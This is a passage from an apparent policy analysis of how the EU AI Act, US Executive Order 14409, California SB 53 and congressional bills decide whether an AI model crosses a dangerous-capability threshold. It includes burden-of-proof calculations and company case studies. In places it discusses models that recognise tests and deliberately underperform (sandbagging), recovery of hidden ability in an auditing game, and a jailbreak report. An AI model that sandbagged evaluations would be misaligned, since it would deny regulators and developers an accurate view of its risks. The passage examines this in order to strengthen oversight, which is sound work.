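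Kaur proposes a more direct check called a positive control, which means trying the same procedure on a model known to have the ability. The examiner could take an older model that criminals are known to have used for 60 break-ins and give it to testers who don't know its history. If they also get about 60, their failure with a new model is evidence that it lacks the ability. If they get only 20, that failure is very weak evidence. The procedure must also give a different result for models without the ability. If it succeeds with 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones, a failure is nine times as likely from a harmless model as from a dangerous one. If it instead succeeds with 85% of harmless models, perhaps because the testers do much of the work themselves, a failure is only one and a half times as likely from a harmless model.

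Kaur reports that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never publish how often their tests succeed with them. An official could require those figures with little extra work. Even a high success rate would not show that the tests work on a new model that recognises them and deliberately underperforms. No older model can serve as a control for an ability that no model has had before. A developer could train a copy to have that ability, but a newly taught ability may be much easier to bring out than one a model acquired unnoticed.

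## How AI laws and bills make the ruling today

None of the laws in force in December 2026 defines capability as precisely as the stated-actor clause. The EU presumes it from computing power, the US government relies on a classified test, and California lets developers choose their own thresholds.

| | EU AI Act | US Executive Order 14409 | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training compute above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, high measured capability or a Commission decision | A developer volunteers a model | Training compute above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue |
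| Who measures | Mainly the developer | Federal agencies | The developer |
| Elicitation required | No fixed level for classification; "state of the art" afterwards for developers that sign a code | Not public | Whatever the developer's own framework provides |
| Who decides | European Commission | Director of the NSA | No official rules on capability |
| Challenge or reopening | Rebuttal, reassessment after six months, EU courts | No rights under the order | Courts, but only on whether the developer broke the law |

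### The EU's compute presumption

The AI Act places extra duties on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk," which are broadly those powerful enough to cause harm across the EU. Their developers must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the Act as amended in July 2026, a model falls into this class if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

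The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models, so the threshold is relative. In the break-in example, the threshold would be roughly the best models' record instead of 50 programs. If that record rose from 55 to 90, a model that scored 60 could fall below the threshold without changing. The comparison is also reliable only if both the model and the most advanced models were tested well.

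The compute presumption lets the Commission avoid most of these difficulties. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is about a month's work for 10,000 chips that each perform 400 trillion operations a second. Failing a test on purpose doesn't change how much computing went into a model's training. The model that scored 20 and could reach 60 would be in the class if its training took 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, even if no test had shown that it could reach 60.

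A model trained with less compute than the presumption requires still belongs in the class if it has high-impact capabilities, and its developer must then notify the Commission. But the developer usually runs the tests, and if its testing is weak, it may never see a score high enough to indicate that it must notify the Commission.

Even compute involves some estimation. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines for developers of general-purpose models give a standard approximation, which is 6 times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of training tokens. For 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the result is 9 × 10<sup>24</sup>, just under the threshold. The guidelines accept an error of up to 30%, so the true figure could be as high as 11.7 × 10<sup>24</sup>, which is over the threshold. They also count the compute a developer uses to generate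 training data. Otherwise, a developer could have a large model generate a small one's training data and report only the small one's compute.

The compute rules mostly don't cover fine-tuning. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model normally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The 1% fine-tune discussed earlier would be far below that threshold, even if it raised the score from 20 to 60.

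### Rebuttal, designation and reassessment

Under the procedure on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the capability condition or of learning that the model will meet it. With the notification, the developer may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the developer fails to demonstrate this, the Commission rejects the arguments and the model stays in the systemic-risk class, so an unsettled question is decided against the developer.

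The timing makes a good rebuttal hard to write. A developer that knows in March that its training run will pass the threshold in June has no finished model to test. The July 2025 guidelines therefore accept forecasts of benchmark results as well as actual results. But a convincing forecast would have to include gains from better scaffolding and larger token budgets after release, which are hard to predict.

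Article 52 also lets a developer concede that its model is as capable as the best models and still argue that it presents no systemic risk. The phrase "due to its specific characteristics" seems to limit that argument to the model itself, so a promise to check customers' identities would probably not be enough. Winning the argument would not show that the model lacks the capability.

The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria, which include the model's size, training data, compute, types of input and output, benchmark results and number of users. The benchmark criterion covers what the model can do without further training, how readily it learns new tasks, how autonomous it is and what tools it can use. This includes some scaffolding, but the criterion is vague about what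 an attacker could achieve with fine-tuning.

Some of the criteria have little to do with capability. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once it has 10,000 registered business users there. It makes sense to count users when estimating risk, since a flaw in a widely used model affects more people, but a designation that relies on that count is not purely a ruling on capability.

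After a designation, the developer must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer must wait at least another six months before asking again. Each request must give objective, detailed and new reasons. A developer might point to progress in other models, since a model that was among the best in January may be far behind by December. Article 52 has no equivalent procedure for a model that entered the class through the compute presumption.

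The Commission does not have to wait six months. If an outsider publishes a scaffold that raises an unclassified model's score from 20 to 60, nothing in Article 52 prevents the Commission from designating the model the next day. This asymmetry is useful because new scaffolds can appear at any time.

The developer can also ask the EU's General Court to annul a Commission decision, normally within two months. On complex technical questions, EU judges usually look for manifest errors and don't redo the assessment, so a developer would probably lose if its only objection were that it prefers its own scaffold to the Commission's.

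### Testing after classification

EU law becomes much more specific about elicitation after a model has entered the class. Developers can show that they meet their duties by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI accepted only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta refused. A developer that doesn't follow the code must show compliance another way.

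The Safety and Security chapter requires at least state-of-the-art elicitation, with methods that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model, such as sandbagging. It mentions scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning, better instructions and more computing power at test time. Testers must be at least as good at elicitation as the people likely to misuse the model, and must match the conditions in which customers will use it.

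In the terms used earlier, this combines best known elicitation with a stated actor. But the chapter doesn't specify that actor's budget, deadline or level of skill. One developer might test for a lone amateur and another for a criminal group with $100,000, and both could say they had considered the relevant attackers. The European Commission could reduce this freedom by publishing a few reference actors, which would also make developers' results comparable.

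Signatories must use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own staff. They can rely on their own staff alone if the model is about as safe as one that has already passed an assessment, or if they have searched and cannot find a suitable evaluator. The second exception is understandable because there are few such evaluators, but the shortage doesn't make a developer's own results more reliable.

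The chapter also requires developers to give enough independent evaluators free access, after release, to the most capable version of the model, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. Testing that last version makes evaluators less likely to mistake refusals for inability. Models similar to those already found safe are exempt, as with the pre-release evaluations.

Under the code, developers also set their own levels of dangerous capability, which must be measurable. They must allow a safety margin for under-elicitation and later improvements, but the chapter doesn't fix the margin's size. So the law often places a model in the regulated class because of its compute, and the developer then judges which dangerous abilities it has. The Commission's AI Office can question that judgement. For their most capable models, developers must normally send the office an updated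 report at least every six months, so they can't rely indefinitely on a low score from the first round of tests.

The Act lets the Commission check a developer's claims by evaluating the model itself or appointing independent experts to do so, and the Commission can demand access to the model for these evaluations. This power matters most when a developer's results look too low, because the Commission's experts can try elicitation methods that the developer left out.

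### The NSA's classified test

The White House's Executive Order 14409 comes closer to judging capability directly than the EU's compute presumption does, because it starts with a test. Section 3 directs several agencies to build a classified benchmark of advanced hacking ability and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." The order contains no compute figure and doesn't say how testers should elicit a model's abilities. Since the benchmark covers only hacking, a model could be very good at helping people make biological weapons and still not count as a covered frontier model.

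The process is voluntary for developers. A developer can ask the government to determine whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners," such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The draft clause would give its three programmers 60 days. Government examiners have more staff and money than three programmers, but they may need much of their 30 days just to build and debug a scaffold.

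The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme could leave gaps if developers refuse to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short. Hess's *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (2026) reports that the review exempts American open-weight models, which anyone can download. If that is correct, the government has left out the models for which a missed threshold crossing is hardest to correct.

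The order gives "such a determination" to the director of the NSA, right after a clause about both assessing models and determining the threshold. This wording leaves unclear whether the director sets the threshold, applies it to particular models or does both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets the order as giving the director both jobs, and objects that no outsider with the right expertise would then be in a position to catch errors.

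The proposal would bring in research centres that the government funds but doesn't run directly, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres take no money from the developers whose models they would assess, and many already have secure facilities and staff who have worked on AI and cybersecurity. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The extra step would take more time and money, but according to the proposal, the increase would be manageable.

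A second team would be especially useful for elicitation. If the NSA's examiners get 20 break-ins and believe their scaffold is good, they have little reason to keep looking for a better one. Another team with a different scaffold might get 60. A team of lawyers checking that the first team followed its procedure would not reveal the difference.

A developer that disagrees with the NSA has few options. The order provides no appeal or reassessment, and under section 5 it creates no enforceable rights against the government. Agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate." A developer could try to sue under general administrative law, but American courts usually review only agency decisions that have legal consequences. A label in a voluntary scheme may have none, even if it worries the developer's customers and investors.

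### Restrictions before the test was ready

Section 3 also states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release. An article in Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created such a system without authority from an existing statute or a new one from Congress.

The government nevertheless restricted access to new models while agencies were still working on the benchmark, due on 1 August. It forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable in June, as described earlier. On 26 June, OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a limited group the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

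Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the action against Anthropic arbitrary. Apparently, Amazon had reported a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, and the government acted without a formal testing process or an agreed threshold. A jailbreak can show that users can reach an ability the developer meant to block, but not how strong that ability is or whether other models on the market have it too. That evidence might justify an emergency measure, but it isn't enough to rule that a model has crossed a capability threshold.

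The legal basis was also doubtful. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog examined the theory that giving foreigners access to a model exports its future outputs. Those outputs don't exist yet, so access to them is only potential, and the export-control bureau has said that potential access does not count as a release. The government could in principle have put the model itself on its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 the Trump administration rescinded the Biden-era rule whose entry would have covered model weights.

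Using export controls can also make the decision harder to challenge. Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the usual court review of federal agency decisions, although developers can still bring constitutional claims. A developer might therefore have less protection under an improvised ban than under an openly compulsory licensing law.

Critics with very different politics say the result is licensing in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation predicted in June that the order would work as an involuntary preapproval system and later cited both restrictions as confirmation. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only." If these critics are right, developers face the burdens of a licensing system without the published criteria and right of appeal that normally come with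 one.

### Who may see the test

The administration finished the voluntary framework in August but has not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the legal group Protect Democracy has sued to enforce its request for information. Conner also asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments, which is unclear while the text is secret. Such a restriction could affect the UK's AISI, which has published some of the best evidence on elicitation.

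Secrecy has also favoured large companies. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that the big developers had read the framework, while most open-source developers had not seen it. A large developer could use it to plan its testing and release date, while a small one might learn where the threshold was only when officials objected.

There are still good reasons to classify some of the test. Secret questions are less likely to leak into training data, and they make it harder for a developer to remove only the skills the benchmark measures while leaving similar ones intact. The benchmark may also include unpatched flaws in real software, or hacking techniques that the NSA does not want foreign governments to learn. Publishing those would help attackers even if the model being tested was not dangerous.

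This argument justifies keeping the test questions secret much better than it justifies keeping the rules secret. The government could publish the type of attacker it has in mind, the token budget, the number of attempts and the score at which a model is covered, without revealing any tasks. A developer could then build a similar test and estimate whether its model would be covered. Some developers would aim to stay just below the published score, which is a real drawback, but officials could respond by testing their models more thoroughly.

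If the government must keep even the rules secret, it can give independent reviewers with security clearances access to everything, as the Federation of American Scientists' proposal would. The reviewers could then check whether a model failed because it lacked the skill or because it didn't have a working command line.

Outside checks are also increasing through external audits. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, reported a deal on 3 December between the administration's AI task force and company leaders. It gives developers until the end of the month to hire external safety auditors, but the underlying accord is nonbinding. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) lists the companies involved as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. An auditor might find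 that a company's tests were too weak, but since the company hires the auditor, officials would want to know what access the auditor had and whether it could publish unfavorable findings.

### How the states avoid the question

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU figure. Computing used for later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Regardless of its capabilities, a model trained with 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations falls under the EU's presumption but outside the California law. Developers covered by the California law have additional duties if their annual revenue is above $500 million.

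A large developer must publish and follow a framework that includes the thresholds it uses to identify potentially catastrophic capabilities. Before releasing a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and describe the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. But the state doesn't choose the thresholds or require a particular standard of elicitation.

Suppose a developer sets its threshold at 50 break-ins. It gives the model one attempt per program and no tools, records a score of 20 and describes all this accurately. If its framework requires no more than that, it has probably complied, even though criminals could get 60. Publication lets outside researchers see and criticise the weak testing, but they cannot make the developer run the test again.

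The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A judge in such a case might have to examine what the model can do, but only to decide whether the developer misled people about it. A developer that honestly reported what its poor testers found could therefore win even if its model was dangerous.

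New York came closer to requiring an official judgement. The version of the RAISE Act that the state legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so somebody would have had to decide which models did. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after negotiating amendments that made it much more like California's law, which emphasises compute, revenue and disclosure.

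Illinois has taken a similar approach. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus that developers should implement and publish safety frameworks. Relying on these frameworks is much easier for a state with few AI specialists than running its own hacking tests. It also means that nobody in the state government has to rule on whether a model with a low score lacks the capability or the test failed to detect it.

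From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the law's definitions each year. That could keep the compute threshold up to date as training becomes more efficient, but the legislature would have to adopt the changes. Even a perfect compute figure would not show which of two models trained with the same amount of compute was better at hacking.

### Three bills in Congress

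Members of Congress have proposed making the government formally responsible for the ruling. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Congress had enacted none of them by early December 2026.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | Revised FRONTIER Act |
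|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Discussion draft | Introduced in the Senate | Revised House bill |
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| Condition for release | Model meets government safety standards | Government approval | No binding federal safety standards |
| Power to block | Yes | Yes, by refusing approval | Yes |

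The FRONTIER Act is the oldest of the three. *Congress moves at tech pace* reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the original bill on 23 July with four cosponsors from both parties. It was the core of a much longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revised version.

Who tests a model could greatly affect its score. Government evaluators inside a company could ask engineers how the model works, inspect saved copies from training and compare the company's hacking tests with the tests it runs on features it wants to sell. They would also be well placed to fine-tune the model on a demonstration. Fine-tuning this way recovered more hidden ability in the auditing game than the other methods. An independent organisation could do all this too if it had the same access.

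Evaluators who spend years inside a company may come to share its view of what counts as a reasonable test. For this reason, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long an inspector can be stationed at one power plant. An independent organisation is less likely to do so, but if developers can choose and pay it, they may prefer one whose tests tend to produce low scores. Congress could reduce that problem by having the regulator assign the organisation and charge developers for its work.

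Under the SAFE AI Act, these tests would take place before a company uses a model internally, as well as before public release. Testing before internal use is valuable if the danger is a model acting on its own, since it might cause harm from inside the company's network. The voluntary access in Executive Order 14409 comes before release to trusted partners, when the developer's own staff may already have been using the model for months.

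The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, require companies to set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities." To enforce such bounds, examiners would have to test successive models in the same way, as AISI does with its low token limit. If a model scores 20 in January and its successor scores 60 in June, after the examiner has switched to a better scaffold, some of the increase may come from the scaffold.

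The bills' sponsors emphasise outside checking. Celeste Maloy, the SAFE AI Act's Republican sponsor, said the bill "brings in an outside set of eyes" to check companies' work, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The announcement also promised civil penalties, emergency powers against immediate dangers and due process for developers.

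Due process would matter greatly under any of these bills, because an official could keep a product off the market. Unless the final text provides otherwise, a developer could normally challenge the regulator's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act. Judges would ask whether the regulator had considered the relevant evidence and explained its conclusion. An official who ruled that a model scoring 20 crosses a threshold of 50 would therefore need to document the likely elicitation gap, for instance with results from fine-tuning or similar models. Saying only that tests can understate ability would be a weak explanation, since that applies to every model.

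Under the SAFE AI Act, emergency orders would be available almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028. Until then, the Commerce Secretary could halt a model in an emergency, but probably without the routine testing that the bill is meant to create.

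## Who must prove what, and how firmly

An official will often finish testing a model and still be unsure whether it crosses the threshold. Suppose the threshold is breaking into 50 programs out of 100. The model broke into 20 with one attempt at each, and a similar model from another company reached 60 after fine-tuning, but nobody has fine-tuned this one. The official thinks there is a 30% chance that it crosses the threshold. Whether that 30% leads to a ruling of yes or no depends on four rules that people often lump together as "the burden of proof."

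The duty to produce evidence determines which side automatically loses a point if the file contains no evidence on it. Here the file lacks a fine-tuning result. If the agency had to supply one before ruling against the model, the model still counts as below the threshold for now. If the developer had to supply one and didn't, the official can rule, without weighing any evidence, that the model crosses the threshold.

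The burden of persuasion is the burden of proof in the strict sense. It determines who loses if the evidence doesn't settle the question. The standard of proof is how convincing that party's evidence must be. Courts rarely attach percentages to their standards, but percentages make it easier to see how the two rules combine:

| Who must persuade the official | How sure the official must be | The model crosses if the probability of a crossing is | Ruling at 30% |
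|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | More likely than not | Above 50% | Does not cross |
| Developer | More likely than not | 50% or more | Does not cross |
| Agency | 75% | 75% or more | Does not cross |
| Developer | 75% | Above 25% | Crosses |
| Developer | 90% | Above 10% | Crosses |

Under the ordinary civil standard, "more likely than not," shifting the burden of proof from the agency to the developer changes the ruling only when the evidence is exactly balanced. A legislature that shifts the burden without raising the standard therefore changes very little, at least for officials willing to estimate a probability.

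A rebuttable presumption starts from a simple fact, such as training compute. If the law presumed that every model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations crosses the threshold, the official would start from that conclusion. The developer's burden depends on the kind of presumption. In ordinary American civil trials, a presumption shifts only the duty to produce evidence to the developer. The developer would submit the score of 20, and the agency would still have to persuade the official, which it can't do at 30%. A stronger presumption also shifts the burden of persuasion, as Article 52 of the AI Act does.

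Unless Congress says otherwise, the US Administrative Procedure Act puts the burden of proof in formal agency hearings on whoever proposes the order. The Supreme Court held in 1994 that this means the burden of persuasion. An agency that wants to restrict a model already on the market would therefore have to prove its case. Under a licensing law, though, the developer would probably carry the burden even if the law didn't say so, because a developer that applies for permission is proposing the order.

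### Setting the cut-off

The right cut-off depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the model crosses the threshold, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed crossing, each compared with a correct ruling. Then:

- expected cost of ruling that the model crosses = (1 − p) × F
- expected cost of ruling that it does not = p × M

The official should rule that the model crosses when the second cost is larger. Rearranging p × M > (1 − p) × F gives:

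p > F / (F + M)

If a missed crossing is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. This matches the last row of the table, where the developer must make the official 90% sure that the model does not cross. If the two errors are equally bad, the cut-off is 50%. Requiring the agency to reach 75% makes sense only if a false alarm is three times as bad as a miss.

Nobody can precisely measure the harm of a missed crossing when the result might be an epidemic, but a rough estimate is enough. If the official judges a missed crossing to be five times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off is 17%. If it is 20 times as bad, the cut-off is about 5%. A model with a 30% probability of having crossed the threshold would be ruled over it in both cases. To use the formula, the official must also state the ratio, so other people can dispute it.

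The cut-off should be different for different duties. Suppose a missed crossing costs the public $900 million on average, and any of the duties would prevent that loss. If a false alarm leads to $10 million of unnecessary outside testing, the cut-off is 10 / 910, or about 1%. If it keeps a harmless model off the market for a year, at a cost of $600 million, the cut-off is 600 / 1,500, or 40%. When the probability of a crossing is 30%, the official should order the testing but not block the release. The official can't do this if the statute attaches both duties to a single ruling.

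### The same failure on two tests

If a model fails the test, it is less likely to cross the threshold, but how much less depends on how good the test is. Suppose that 40% of 1,000 models like the one in the file cross the threshold, and that the test wrongly flags 5% of those that don't.

If the test catches 70% of real crossings, it misses 120 of the 400 models that cross. Of the 600 that don't cross, 570 correctly fail. So 120 of the 690 models that fail do cross, and the remaining probability is about 17%. With a 10% cut-off, the official rules that the model crosses even though it failed. If the test catches 95% of real crossings, it misses only 20 models that cross. The remaining probability is then 20 / 590, or about 3%, and the official clears the model.

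So the same failure leads to opposite rulings, and the developer with the weaker test loses. This gives developers a useful incentive to pay for better tests. They would have no such incentive if the agency had to show that a crossing was more likely than not, because both developers would then win. With these figures, a test has to catch about 84% of real crossings before a model can be cleared by failing it.

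The official needs good grounds for both the catch rate and the starting figure of 40%. The catch rate can come from positive controls. The starting figure might come from how often models with similar training compute and general ability were found to cross the threshold after thorough testing. This figure matters as much as the test does. If it were 25% instead of 40%, a failure on the weaker test would leave a slightly under 10% chance that the model crosses, and the model would not be treated as crossing the threshold. An official should therefore write down the starting figure and the reasons for it before seeing the result.

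An official left with a 17% probability that the model crosses the threshold can also order the better test. Ruling against the model at once has an expected loss equal to 0.83 false alarms. Running the better test first and following its result reduces that to about 0.12, so the retest is worthwhile unless the delay does more harm than about 0.7 of a false alarm. This assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes. If both use the same poor scaffold, the second will probably miss a capability that the first missed.

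### Should doubt count against the developer?

The argument for placing the burden of proof on developers is that a model's failure on a test is weak evidence that it lacks the ability, that the developer can elicit the model's abilities more easily than anyone else, and that missing a crossing does more harm than a false alarm. Any remaining doubt should therefore count against the developer. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose a particularly strict version of this in *Declare and Justify*. Outside experts would review the developer's assumptions about its tests, and development would stop if the developer could not justify them.

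If a model's failure on tests is weak evidence that it lacks an ability, however, the developer may have no way to show that the model is below the capability threshold, especially where the worry is a model acting on its own. If the developer had to prove that no method could bring out the ability, it would always lose, and the threshold would cover every model the agency examined.

A developer can realistically meet this burden only if what it must prove is finite. The stated-actor clause helps by limiting the question to what two teams with fixed budgets could do. An agency could go further and publish a list of required work, such as fine-tuning on a demonstration, a 50-million-token budget and a successful positive control. If the model still failed the tests after that work, the developer would have met its burden unless the agency had specific evidence to the contrary.

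The developer can elicit a system's capabilities at little extra cost because it already has the weights, the engineers and the computers, but it also has the most to gain from a low score. Even developers that try to follow strict rules can fall short. In October 2024, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as having the model reason in writing or choosing the best of several answers, though it believed the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. A 10% cut-off discourages weak tests only if the official knows how weak they are, and a developer that supplies both the result and the catch rate can exaggerate the catch rate.

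This is a good reason to separate the duty to produce evidence from the job of testing. The developer can supply the logs, a copy of the model for fine-tuning and the results of its own tests. An evaluator the developer did not choose then runs the deciding test.

Whether misses do more harm than false alarms depends partly on the developer. A $1 million elicitation campaign costs 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that earns $500 million, but half of annual revenue for a company that earns $2 million. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, recommends using training compute as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny but does not decide the outcome. Training a leading model costs millions of dollars, so the filter would spare small companies, universities and individual researchers, but not a non-profit that trains a very large model.

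A false alarm may stop developers of downloadable models from publishing at all, because they can't vet users or watch for misuse once the weights are public. But a missed crossing is also worse for a downloadable model, because nobody can recall the copies. If both errors become three times as harmful, the cut-off stays the same. The case for leniency towards open developers therefore needs evidence that openness increases the harm from false alarms by a larger factor than the harm from misses.

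Even if all three premises hold, an official can count the same worry twice. The 10% cut-off already reflects the belief that misses are nine times as bad as false alarms. Suppose the official also raises the starting figure from 40% to 70% to be safe. A model that failed the better test would then have an 11% chance of crossing, which is above the cut-off, so the official would rule against it even though no new evidence supported the higher starting figure. The official should account for caution when setting the cut-off and keep the probability an honest estimate.

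The argument strongly supports requiring developers to produce evidence. It also supports giving them the burden of persuasion, but only where a developer with a harmless model could realistically meet it.

### When companies could not rule it out

Two leading developers have already taken on a similar burden. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its policy required stricter safeguards for any model that reached a capability threshold or that the company had not yet shown to be "sufficiently far below" one. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

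Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed that threshold. It could not rule this out because the model did clearly better than its predecessor on some of the relevant tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic therefore added filters that block help with biological weapons and strengthened its protection against theft of the weights. It kept testing and said it might remove the protections if they proved unnecessary. It also noted that a model's status takes longer to determine the closer the model is to a threshold.

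In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code, as having "High" biological capability. Its threshold for "High" was that a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) states that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model met this threshold. But earlier models had been "on the cusp," and OpenAI reasoned that several small improvements could together take a model over the threshold. An employee quoted by Fortune (2025) said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive safeguards.

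The evidence for the ruling was mixed. The agent correctly answered four of ten biology questions that required extensive literature searches, while an earlier model, o3, averaged 1.5. Outside experts thought the agent could save trained users days of research, but that its errors could set semi-experienced users back by months. OpenAI did not apply the same caution to hacking, where it ruled the agent below High because its results were comparable to o3's, although it warned that those results were probably lower bounds too. That is reasonable if OpenAI had good reason to think o3 was well below the hacking threshold. In August 2025, OpenAI used almost the same words about biological risk when it decided to treat gpt-5-thinking as High.

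These rulings cost the companies fairly little. Anthropic (2026) later described the cost of its new safeguards as reasonable, but warned that one company might not be able to put the safeguards for higher capability levels in place alone. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that under earlier versions of the policy, the company had committed to pause development if it could not implement adequate safeguards before reaching the next level. A precautionary ruling at a higher level could therefore have led to a very expensive pause.

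Anthropic's doubts have not led to the same result at the higher thresholds. In February 2026, it ruled that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It responded to the doubt by publishing a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had promised to do for all future models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

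The company faced the same difficulty with CB-2, its threshold for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. In June, Anthropic placed Claude Mythos 5 below CB-2 but found the judgement much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, reached the same conclusion "with some uncertainty." MCNAIR reviewed the published evidence and found that this ruling depended mostly on the model's failures when people tested it by hand. If the law had required Anthropic to prove that the model was below CB-2, the company would have needed much more evidence to support what those failures suggested.

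In a test of running influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without refusals scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed to have become too easy and the targets were simulated people. Those are fair criticisms of the test, but if the developer bears the burden of proof, an inconclusive result counts against the model.

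Setting low cut-offs for cheap safeguards and higher ones for expensive safeguards is consistent with the error-cost rule, but it is equally consistent with self-interest. A company pays for its own false alarms, while other people suffer most of the harm from the crossings it misses. Its cut-off will therefore tend to be higher than is best for the public, even if it estimates the probability of a crossing honestly.

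Another drawback of precaution is that a ruling of "cannot rule out" may be enough to impose a duty on one model's developer without persuading anyone that the danger is real. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them isn't strong evidence that the risk is high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The company adopted safeguards but found that its uncertainty gave other companies and governments little reason to act.

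Hacking ability can be easier to settle. OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in a forthcoming model called Astra. One way for a model to reach that level is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI immediately tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

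On 1 September, OpenAI ruled that Astra met the threshold (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark of known flaws, but the answers might have leaked into its training data, so the company built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI released Astra two days after the ruling, with stronger safeguards and an accompanying *Safety overview* (2026).

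The doubt lasted 25 days and delayed parts of Astra's development and release. It ended because the model succeeded. Examiners can safely let a model attack their own copy of a browser, but they can't let one help a novice make a real pathogen, so doubts about biological weapons are likely to last much longer. In either case, a provisional ruling needs a deadline or a review date, since a developer might otherwise wait years for an answer.

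### How much suspicion is enough

An official who restricts a company's product needs grounds that will stand up in court, while the company itself can restrict it on a hunch. In *Pfizer Animal Health* (T-13/99), a case about antibiotics, European judges considered how strong those grounds must be.

In December 1998, the Council of the EU banned the use of four antibiotics to promote growth in farm animals. It feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and that the resistance would spread to people. Pfizer, the world's only producer of one of the drugs, virginiamycin, asked the Court of First Instance to annul the ban. It had a good argument, because the EU's own scientific committee had found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had already banned the drug, and had concluded that the Danish data did not justify a ban.

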